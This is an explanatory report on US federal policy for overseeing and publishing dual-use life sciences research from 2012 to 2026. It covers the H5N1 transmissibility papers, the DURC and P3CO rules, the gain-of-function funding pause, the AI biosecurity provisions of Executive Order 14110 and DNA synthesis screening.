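# US government policy on publishing dual-use life sciences research, 2012 to 2026

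## The H5N1 influenza papers and the 2012 policy

Dual-use research is done for legitimate purposes but produces results that someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads can help a health ministry prepare for an epidemic, but it can also help someone start one. The US government has little direct power over what biologists publish, but it pays for much of their work. Since 2012 it has used its role as a funder to issue a series of policies on which projects its agencies must review, what conditions they attach, and what they may ask of scientists who want to publish. The most recent policies came out in July and November 2026.

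"Dual use" used to mean technology with both military and civilian applications. The classic case was nuclear physics, and biologists came to the subject late. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces much of the change to 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers reported an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and in the autumn someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the press. In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory panel of outside experts. Nearly all life science could count as dual-use, so the board defined a small subset, "dual use research of concern" (DURC), whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

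### Classify it or leave it alone

The government already had a rule on publication. In September 1985, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The agency classifies the results if national security requires control over them, and otherwise leaves them unrestricted. Agencies are supposed to make this decision before they award a grant and review it periodically.

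Reagan's officials wrote the rule with Soviet collection of American technology in mind. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Defense Department did so again in 2010. Officials also have limited power to classify research. According to the National Academies, a 2009 executive order lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced by or for it, and forbids them to classify basic research not clearly related to national security. The exceptions concern nuclear weapons and certain patent applications.

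The directive also allows restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law is the obvious candidate. The Commerce Department licenses the export of listed technologies and of technical information about them, and showing such information to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. Fundamental research is exempt, but Gottron and Shea (2012) point out in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress, that researchers lose the exemption if their funder requires a security review of the manuscript before publication. An agency that writes such a review into a grant, hoping for a light form of control, may therefore bring the whole project under export law.

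Neither route gives officials a general power over journals. Editors had taken on some responsibility in January 2003, when a group that included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) met in Washington. They agreed in the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) that some information is too dangerous to print, but admitted that they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". Under the statement, if an editor concludes that the potential harm outweighs the benefit, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

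Two cases in 2005 tested the arrangement. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) objected to a paper modeling an attack on the milk supply, and PNAS delayed the paper and met with officials before publishing it. The NSABB approved a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus but suggested changes to the text. According to the National Academies, *Science* published the paper without those changes. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserve a thoughtful hearing but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" just because they find it sensitive.

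### Two papers and two verdicts

H5N1 avian influenza, or bird flu, rarely infects people but is very dangerous when it does. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could ever do so easily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most federal medical research, paid several groups to find out. Two of them, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. In 2011 Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, a British journal, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*, an American one. According to Gottron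 and Shea, NIH did not learn that the results were dual-use until then.

The government asked the NSABB for advice, and the board unanimously recommended redacting the papers, so that the journals would publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. HHS agreed and passed this nonbinding advice to the authors and editors in December 2011. In an article collected in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to the one physicists had faced in the 1940s. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments. Both journals voluntarily held the papers back.

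The government said it would build a secure way to give the redacted details to people with a legitimate need, such as laboratories that watch for dangerous flu strains, but this proved very hard to do. It was unclear who would decide who qualified, or who would stop recipients from passing the material on. The law added to the difficulty. Unclassified records held by an agency are open to freedom-of-information requests unless an exemption applies, and the National Academies note that passages cut from a paper on security grounds may require an export licence before anyone sends them to a foreigner. Many of the people who needed the details most worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating.

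WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. They judged that nobody could set up a system for sharing the redacted material in time, and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing because the research techniques were not new. They preferred publishing both papers in full, after a safety review and an effort to explain the studies to the public. HHS stood by the December advice for the moment, but NIH asked both authors for revised manuscripts with the clarifications they had given in Geneva.

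The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30 and heard a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications. The majority stated in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the revised papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning that they would not let someone misuse the work in the near term. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper was immediately enabling.

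One of the six, Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, wrote a letter of protest that soon leaked. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), an article in his centre's own CIDRAP News, reports his argument that NIH staff had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. He wrote that the technical experts had a stake in the result because they did the same kind of research as the authors, and that the security briefing was one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. He also thought the board had only "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier had told the meeting about further results that were not yet in any manuscript.

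CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes a letter in which Amy Patterson of NIH answered Osterholm point by point. She wrote that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider the old ones, that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and made no comment on it, and that other members had found the briefing thorough. Because the meeting was closed and part of the evidence was secret, an outsider cannot really settle whether the agenda was slanted. Osterholm's complaint about the experts is harder to dismiss. Patterson replied that board members are themselves impartial experts, but that does not provide the independent assessment he had asked for.

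HHS told the journals on April 20 that it supported full publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own risk assessment and announced that they would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to a paper in future. Also in April, the government narrowed the NSABB's charter and removed the board's authority to review specific experiments.

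The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence for his manuscript, the only legally binding demand that any government made over either paper. It treated the manuscript as an export under European Union rules, which exempt fundamental research but not applied research. Fouchier insisted that his work was fundamental and threatened to publish without a licence, at the risk of up to six years in prison, but he then applied under protest and received one in late April. The Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the requirement in court. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that a district court backed the government in 2013, but that an appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015 on the ground that the centre, having received its licence, had nothing to sue over. So no court finally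 decided whether a government may require an export licence for a virology paper.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The argument for withholding details rested on the size of the possible harm. Board members wrote in January 2012 that the details could help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus, and that a pandemic from it would be a catastrophe for which the world was unprepared. Fouchier thought this far-fetched. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as saying that terrorists had much easier options than a difficult piece of virology. Gottron and Shea took a middle position that seems fair. Copying the work would take real skill even with the methods in hand, and nobody knew how the viruses would behave in people, but the possible harm was so great that even a low probability of it was worrying.

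Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would improve surveillance. Fouchier said that if health officials knew which genetic changes to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in the field and stop the outbreak early. The dissenters on the board objected that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, that watching for the published changes might distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Osterholm added that experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would not fundamentally change practice in affected countries without major new resources. The majority conceded that the benefits needed more research, but cited new field evidence on how the virus was evolving.

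International cooperation was the other large consideration. Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, countries share flu samples and in return receive some of the benefits of research on them. Countries might stop sending samples if the results were withheld from them. Both the board's majority and Patterson worried that the United States would appear to be hiding health information from the places most at risk.

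The NSABB never explained how much weight each factor carried in its reversal. The 12-to-6 split suggests that its members still disagreed about the danger of Fouchier's paper. The manuscripts had changed, and redaction no longer looked workable. Even the majority expected future findings that should not be published in full, and the whole board still wanted a secure way to share them.

### The policy of March 2012

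On March 28, a day before the board's second meeting began, the administration issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*. The policy responded to an embarrassment of the H5N1 case, in which the debate had started only after the research was finished. Federal agencies would now look for dual-use risks when they read proposals and progress reports.

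The government adopted the NSABB's definition of DURC but raised the threshold. Under the policy, life sciences research is DURC if officials can reasonably expect, on current understanding, that someone could directly misapply the knowledge or products it yields, and that this misuse would pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The threat may be to people's health and safety, to animals, crops or other plants, to the environment, to materiel or to national security.

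To find such research, an agency first applies a test with two parts. The project must involve at least one of 15 agents and toxins, all of them already under federal rules for handling dangerous pathogens. They are highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, the Ebola, Marburg, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses, the two smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis, toxin-producing strains of the botulism bacterium, and botulinum toxin itself. The project must also produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven effects:

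- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to spread it
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
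- creating or reconstituting an extinct or eradicated agent on the list

The agency still has to decide whether a project that meets both parts fits the definition of DURC, and most such projects do not. In its first review, NIH found 785 projects that used a listed agent or toxin and, as Gottron and Shea report, designated 10 as DURC. Seven of the 10 were on influenza.

The policy has no separate provisions for computational work. Its definition of "life sciences" includes bioinformatics and modelling, so it could in principle cover a project done entirely on computers, but only if the project "involves" a listed agent. The policy does not specify whether a simulated agent counts.

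For each DURC project the agency assesses risks and benefits and then draws up a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or the institution. The plan can change the experiments, add safety measures or require closer monitoring. It can also deal with publication, and here the measures run from mild to severe:

1. The plan can settle how to communicate the results responsibly, including the venue, content, timing and possibly how widely the information goes.
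2. If such measures cannot adequately reduce the risk, the agency can request voluntary redaction.
3. It can classify the research, in accordance with NSDD-189, and consider referring it to another agency for funding.
4. It can refuse to fund the project or end the funding it has.

The agency can write the plan into the grant for a new project. If a project is already under way, the agency considers changing the grant's terms, and if it cannot or does not want to, it asks the institution to follow the plan voluntarily.

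### Running the H5N1 papers through the test

If the policy had existed when Fouchier first applied to NIH, some four or five years before he announced his results in 2011, NIH would almost certainly have flagged the project. The two sides could then have agreed on what he would publish, and how, years before a manuscript reached *Science*. Highly pathogenic avian influenza is on the policy's list of agents. The work aimed to find out whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals, which falls under transmissibility and very probably under host range as well. That aim alone meets the test, so a reviewer would not have needed to foresee any result. Deciding whether the project met the definition of DURC would have taken more judgment, but the NSABB found dual-use concerns in both papers even when it recommended publishing them.

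NIH would also have had some leverage over a Dutch laboratory. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that NIH contract terms required foreign institutions to follow NIH policies and the relevant US regulations. Early notice would not have guaranteed a different decision, however. An official who accepted the surveillance argument could have read the proposal, classified it as DURC and funded it with a plan that allowed full publication.

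If the plan had failed and the finished paper had reached the journal, NIH could have asked for redaction, as HHS did in December 2011, but Fouchier or the editors could have refused. Classification would have been hard to justify for a study of basic virology done in Rotterdam. NIH could have cut off Fouchier's funding, but the results would already have existed. The policy places no obligation on journals. A publication clause in the grant would have been the strongest tool, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with NSDD-189 and could cost the researcher his exemption from export controls. The US government acknowledged the export problem in a footnote but did not resolve it.

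Other research would have escaped review. The standard example is the Australian mousepox study, since mousepox is not on the list, although its close relative smallpox is, and the researchers found their result by accident while working on pest control. Regular progress reports can catch such surprises, but only in projects that use a listed agent. The policy also does not apply to work without federal money, and in 2009 the government paid for only about 53% of the country's basic research and 42% of its applied research. For the research it did fund, the government relied on programme managers. They would spend most of their time clearing harmless projects, and Gottron and Shea warned that they might come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Universities, which were closer to the laboratory work, got formal duties only in 2014.

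## Review by universities, the funding pause and the P3CO framework, 2013 to 2023

The 60-day pause that flu researchers began in January 2012 lasted a year, and the government wrote more rules in that time. In February 2013 it published a draft policy that would give universities duties in finding and managing DURC. On the same day HHS issued a framework for a much narrower set of proposals, those likely to produce highly pathogenic bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals. According to Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013), HHS would consider the scientific and health benefits of such a proposal, its risks and its safety measures before deciding whether to fund it. The two approaches developed side by side over the next ten years, the first dealing mainly with what others might do with the results of research and the second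 with whether the experiment should happen at all.

### Universities take the first look

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, the final university policy, came out on September 24, 2014 and took effect a year later. It keeps the 15 agents and seven effects from the 2012 policy but covers more research on those agents. An American institution that accepts any federal money for life sciences research must review all its research on the listed agents, including projects that a company or charity pays for. The policy does not cover companies that receive no federal money for life sciences research.

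The scientist who leads a project must notify the institution's review committee as soon as the work involves a listed agent, and must include an initial assessment of whether any of the seven effects is likely. The committee checks that assessment, decides whether the project is DURC and, if it is, drafts a risk mitigation plan. The committee needs at least five members, and a university can use its existing biosafety committee or one from outside. Members who work on the project or have a direct financial interest in it must recuse themselves.

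The institution has 30 days after the review to notify the agency that funds the work, or NIH if the money is private. It must report every project that meets both parts of the test, even those the committee decided were not DURC. For DURC, it has 90 days from the committee's decision to submit a draft plan, and the agency should finalize the plan within 60 days of receiving the draft. The research should not go ahead without an approved plan, so a project can be on hold for five months if the institution and the agency both use all their time.

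An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that such policies lack the force of law but become compulsory in practice when agencies write them into the terms of grants.

OSTP, the White House science office, had received 38 responses to the draft, about half of them from universities, hospitals and other research institutions. Of the 18 comments on scope that OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) summarises, 11 were in favour of keeping or narrowing the draft's scope and seven were in favour of widening it. One was a proposal to drop the list of agents and judge projects by the seven effects alone. OSTP kept the list because many institutions had never done such reviews, and promised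 to reconsider once they had some experience.

OSTP conceded more to commenters concerned about administrative burden. Several objected to reviewing proposals before submission, since many are never funded, and OSTP dropped the idea. It also let institutions keep plans already in place under the 2012 policy, and it replaced a yearly assurance of compliance with a certification when they applied for funds. Other commenters doubted that universities had the expertise to recognise DURC, or that committees in different places would reach the same verdict. OSTP responded with membership rules and training materials. These do not address the more basic problem that a university has an interest in the grants its scientists bring in.

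### What "responsible communication" asked of authors

The policy itself tells scientists only to communicate DURC "in a responsible manner" and to follow the approved plan. An optional companion guide, NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), explains what that could involve. The duty starts well before there is a manuscript, because scientists also give away results in talks and conference abstracts. The committee is to ask what is new in the findings, how much is already public, how much skill it would take to misuse them and how soon someone could do so. It also considers whether the information would help disease surveillance or the development of treatments more readily than it would help an attacker. It then has five options:

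1. Publish the work as it is.
2. Publish it with added context, such as its value for public health and the safety measures in the laboratory.
3. Publish it without certain details, and perhaps pass those details privately to selected people.
4. Share the work only with selected people.
5. Do not communicate it to anyone.

The authors can also delay publication until an agreed condition is met. The guide describes restriction as "the rare exception rather than the rule" and advises committees to consider consulting the funder before deciding to redact or withhold the work. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014), a separate set of official answers, also says that calling research DURC does not by itself mean that scientists should not do it or publish it.

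Two problems from the H5N1 affair remained. The third and fourth options depend on a private channel like the one the government failed to build in 2012, and the institution must work out who should receive the details and how. The guide also suggests that the institution or the funder might review a paper before publication. Researchers could still lose their export-control exemption if the funder reviews the paper, and all 15 agents are on the Commerce Department's control list.

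NIH (2014) told grantees that it might write a risk mitigation plan into the terms of an award, as the 2012 policy already allowed. An author who accepted such a plan and then published details that the plan withheld could now put the whole institution's life sciences funding at risk.

The guide also clarified that in silico experiments on the biology of a listed agent, including modelling and bioinformatics, do not require review under either policy. The 2012 policy had left this open. OSTP had asked the public whether to include such experiments, and only two comments were in favour.

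### The funding pause

Several safety lapses at federal laboratories became public over the summer, while OSTP was finishing the university policy. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead, and the agency disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence that laboratories could contain an enhanced virus.

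On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause covered all influenza viruses, including seasonal ones. It did not cover testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more transmissible or more harmful. In November, the government published answers to questions about the pause, which also excluded work on isolated genes and computer-based studies (U.S. Government, 2014).

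Work already under way on federal contracts had to stop, but the government could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might be affected. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins later said that 21 studies had been paused and that 10 of them had eventually received funding through exemptions.

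The announcement surprised many researchers and left some unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had warned that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, called it "really excellent news".

The government expected a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The NSABB first had to advise on how to measure the risks and benefits, a task set out in its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research*, and then recommend a policy. It commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no further oversight. A small part could produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and the board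 wanted a panel with varied expertise to review those proposals before they were funded.

### The P3CO framework

OSTP turned this advice into guidance for federal agencies on January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. The guidance, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, introduced the name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. An agency could resume funding the paused research once it had a suitable review process. HHS issued its own framework on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

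The framework defines the pathogens it covers by their properties, not by a list of agents. A "potential pandemic pathogen" is one that is likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and to be highly virulent. It counts as "enhanced" if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence, so even highly dangerous natural pathogens fall outside the definition. The framework also exempts vaccine development and production, and surveillance such as collecting and sequencing samples.

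A proposal first goes through NIH's ordinary scientific review. If NIH is considering it for funding and expects it to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it refers the proposal to a group of officials and experts at HHS. The group advises on whether to fund the work and under what conditions, and the funding agency makes the final decision. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* and the Scientific American report between them describe eight criteria:

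- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No feasible and equally effective method would be safer.
- The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- The scientists will communicate the results responsibly, in line with the law and the terms of their funding.
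- The type of funding allows continuing federal oversight.
- The work is ethically justifiable.

The criterion on communication makes publication part of the funding decision but does not define an acceptable plan. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012, thought scientists could do this research safely but wanted rules on which findings to make public, which to share only with people who needed them, and which to classify. He told CIDRAP that health officials would need to know, for example, whether Ebola could spread through the air, but said, "I don't want the public to have a blueprint on how to do it".

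Other critics objected to the funding criteria. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained that they did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Lipsitch welcomed the formal review as "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the requirement to look for safer methods. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, he argued, only the dangerous experiment can provide the answer, so the proposal always meets the requirement. His objection is sound, because whether a proposal meets this criterion depends on how the applicant words the question. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that a novel strain is just as risky when made for surveillance, and that the exemption for surveillance was a potentially serious weakness.

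Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent time justifying it. He hoped the new process would be lean rather than bureaucratic. Fouchier, whose approved proposals had been put on hold, planned to resubmit them. Samuel Stanley, the NSABB's chairman, defended such work on the grounds that dangerous strains will evolve anyway and that research helps people recognise and counter them. Collins did not consider the framework a particularly significant change, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these studies throughout the pause.

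HHS reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. Two were flu projects led by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the department cleared in 2018. The public learned of this from the press in February 2019, although OSTP's guidance had asked agencies to be as open as possible about the projects they funded. HHS did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not see how the review group weighed the risks or what it required about publication. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the low number might mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify or that NIH was referring too few projects.

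### A coronavirus under each set of rules

The DURC policies did not cover research on coronaviruses, because none was among the 15 agents. If a university laboratory with an NIH grant wanted to alter a bat coronavirus related to SARS to learn whether it could threaten people, neither NIH nor the university had to consider the seven effects, even if the aim was to increase transmissibility. The university could review the work on its own initiative, but the government would not oversee the result.

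The 2014 pause might have covered work that altered a bat relative of the SARS virus. The pause named SARS viruses, but NIH had to decide case by case whether a bat relative counted and whether the changes were likely to make it more virulent or transmissible in mammals. From December 2017, the P3CO framework could have covered the work without relying on a list of named viruses, if NIH expected the altered virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. That is difficult to predict for a virus that has never infected anyone.

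NIH had to make this decision about a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that supported bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 it decided that the work fell outside the pause. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress in October 2021 that NIH had also judged the work to be outside the P3CO framework, because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. Review by HHS depended on this prediction by NIH's own staff, so HHS's review group never saw the proposal. Tabak added that the viruses studied under the grant could not have become SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because they were too distantly related to it.

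Even if HHS had reviewed and approved a coronavirus project, the only rule on publishing the results would have been the P3CO criterion that Osterholm found too vague. The virus was not on the DURC list, so the university did not have to write a risk mitigation plan with a section on communicating the results. None of these rules would have applied if the laboratory had done the same study entirely on a computer.

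### Pressure for change after COVID-19

In February 2022 the government asked the NSABB to evaluate the DURC policies and the P3CO system. That autumn the board's working group released NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings and Recommendations* (2022), which proposed giving scientists and their institutions specific duties in identifying enhanced pathogens, along with a federal office that could help them. Under P3CO, identifying these pathogens had been mainly the funding agency's job.

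*HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the rule that agencies must refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve such a pathogen. HHS had not set a standard for what that phrase meant, so two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it.

In its final report, the NSABB (2023) found the definition of an enhanced pathogen too narrow. Because the definition required both high transmissibility and high virulence, it could miss a moderately virulent virus that spread easily enough to cause a disaster. The board recommended reviewing work that could turn any pathogen into a serious pandemic threat and removing the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. It also recommended extending DURC review to all human, animal and plant pathogens,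 which would have covered the coronavirus project. In January 2023, more than 150 virologists had published a joint appeal warning that cumbersome or duplicative rules would slow the research needed for the next pandemic. The board's proposals made that concern more pressing because a review of every pathogen would affect many laboratories that had never worked with the 15 agents.

A December 2022 spending act directed OSTP to review the existing rules and to establish or update a policy on federally funded research with pathogens of pandemic potential. The U.S. government cites this provision, now 42 U.S.C. 6627, as a legal basis for its 2024 policy, which merged DURC and P3CO. The provision placed a duty on OSTP, but the resulting rules would still apply to scientists as conditions of their funding.

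## AI enters the policy, 2023 and 2024

While OSTP was working on a policy to merge DURC and P3CO, the White House began to treat AI as a biological risk. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.4 covers the misuse of AI to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Earlier policies had dealt mainly with what scientists might reveal in papers and talks. An AI model trained on biological data might give its users similar knowledge, including some that no scientist had published.

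### Executive Order 14110

President Biden ordered two studies in 2023. For one of them, the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI could help counter them (Federal Register, 2023). The department was to consult AI companies, academics and outside testers, then advise the president on overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models.

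The National Academies were to carry out the second study under a contract with the Defense Department. Biden wanted to know how AI could raise or lower biological risks, and how training generative AI on data that the government hosts, produces, pays for or owns, especially data on pathogens, could affect national security. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the government owns, partly funds or helps to fill some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. If any of this data was too dangerous for training, the government could hold back its own data without having to persuade a journal. Section 4.7 of the order required agencies to review their data for the risk that releasing it could help someone make a weapon, for example by training an AI system.

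Section 4.4 also gave OSTP 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a national security memorandum that resulted from the order added plans for classified tests of whether advanced AI models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats.

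President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but parts of its biological programme survived. The National Academies completed their study, and according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, an order signed in May 2025 renewed the funding condition on DNA purchases. The revocation did not affect the DURC and PEPP policy of May 2024, which was based on 42 U.S.C. 6627 and a 2022 directive on biodefence.

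### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies published the study as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee found that AI tools could already design toxins, although the harm from these would probably stay local. For existing pathogens, the tools could at best predict a few features related to virulence. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would still have to make and test whatever the AI designed. These findings describe the tools of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

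The conclusions about data may last longer. It is hard to tell which parts of a model's training data lead to a given prediction. The National Academies therefore thought it infeasible to remove only the data that would help a model predict, for example, greater virulence, while keeping the data it needs to predict that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The committee thought the main alternative, excluding large amounts of data, was impractical and likely to hinder research. Redaction had also run into difficulty in 2012, even though it was clearer what to cut, because the WHO meeting concluded that experts could work out the missing details of the H5N1 papers.

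The committee recommended building more public datasets for AI and watching what they made possible. It called this an "if-then" strategy. If someone assembles a dataset that clearly links viral sequences to virulence, for example, the government should test whether models can now design for virulence. This keeps data open for as long as possible, but the data may already be public and copied by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, a problem the committee did not really resolve.

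### Screening orders for DNA

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. It covers companies that make DNA and RNA to order and manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let laboratories make their own. Scientists who use federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA or RNA, or a benchtop synthesiser, may buy only from companies that have declared that they follow the framework. Agency heads can make exceptions for health or national security priorities. OSTP later gave researchers a grace period until April 2025, according to a note on the framework.

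The companies vouch for themselves, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. The full text, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC/OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), sets out what they attest to:

- **Sequences:** Suppliers check orders for "sequences of concern". At first these were sequences that best match a pathogen or toxin under federal control, unless they also occur in an unregulated organism.
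- **Customers:** If an order contains such a sequence, the supplier verifies that the customer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a legitimate need for it. The supplier also asks whether the material will go to anyone else. Buyers of synthesisers go through similar checks. A revision in September 2024 made clear that companies should assess the identity of every customer.
- **Reporting:** Companies report potentially illegitimate orders to the authorities, including the FBI where appropriate.
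- **Records:** They keep screening records for at least three years, including their reasons for accepting or rejecting customers whose orders raised a flag.
- **Security:** They protect their computer systems, their customers' identities and any database of dangerous sequences.

The last of these duties restricts publication by requiring anyone who compiles a list of harmful sequences from unregulated organisms to keep it secure. Such a list would help suppliers screen orders, but it could also help an attacker. OSTP planned for suppliers to expand their screening to these sequences on October 13, 2026.

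Screening is useful because officials can hardly withdraw information that is already public. Someone who has read a paper or downloaded a genome still needs the physical material. The framework aims to keep that material from people with no legitimate need for it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The National Academies applied the same reasoning to AI, since a design on a computer becomes a biological threat only when someone produces it. Screening works the same way whether the information came from a journal, a database or an AI model, and it does not require anyone to withhold a paper.

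Gene synthesis screening cannot address pathogens that a laboratory already has, and the framework binds only purchases made with federal life sciences funding. The framework also relies on self-attestation, which *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues "permitted dangerous gaps". It calls for outside audits and tests of companies' screening. AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in late 2025 researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and that most commercial screening programs failed to detect the results.

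### Two categories of research

A week after the framework, on May 6, 2024, OSTP issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. It was to replace both DURC policies and the P3CO framework on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 Trump ordered a replacement for it.

Category 1 is DURC. The test has the same parts as before, but the list of agents is much longer than the original 15. It includes all the pathogens and toxins that federal law regulates as "select agents", all human pathogens in NIH's highest risk group, and most in the second highest. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are among the exceptions. The list also covers human pathogens without a risk group if laboratory guidance recommends one of the two highest levels of containment. *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) explains that existing safeguards,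 such as several classes of drugs, generally reduce the risk from the excluded pathogens.

The seven effects became nine outcomes, which now include making a new toxin. The exception for immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification is gone. The definition of DURC now also covers results that someone could misuse after "minor" modification, and the possible consequences no longer have to be "broad".

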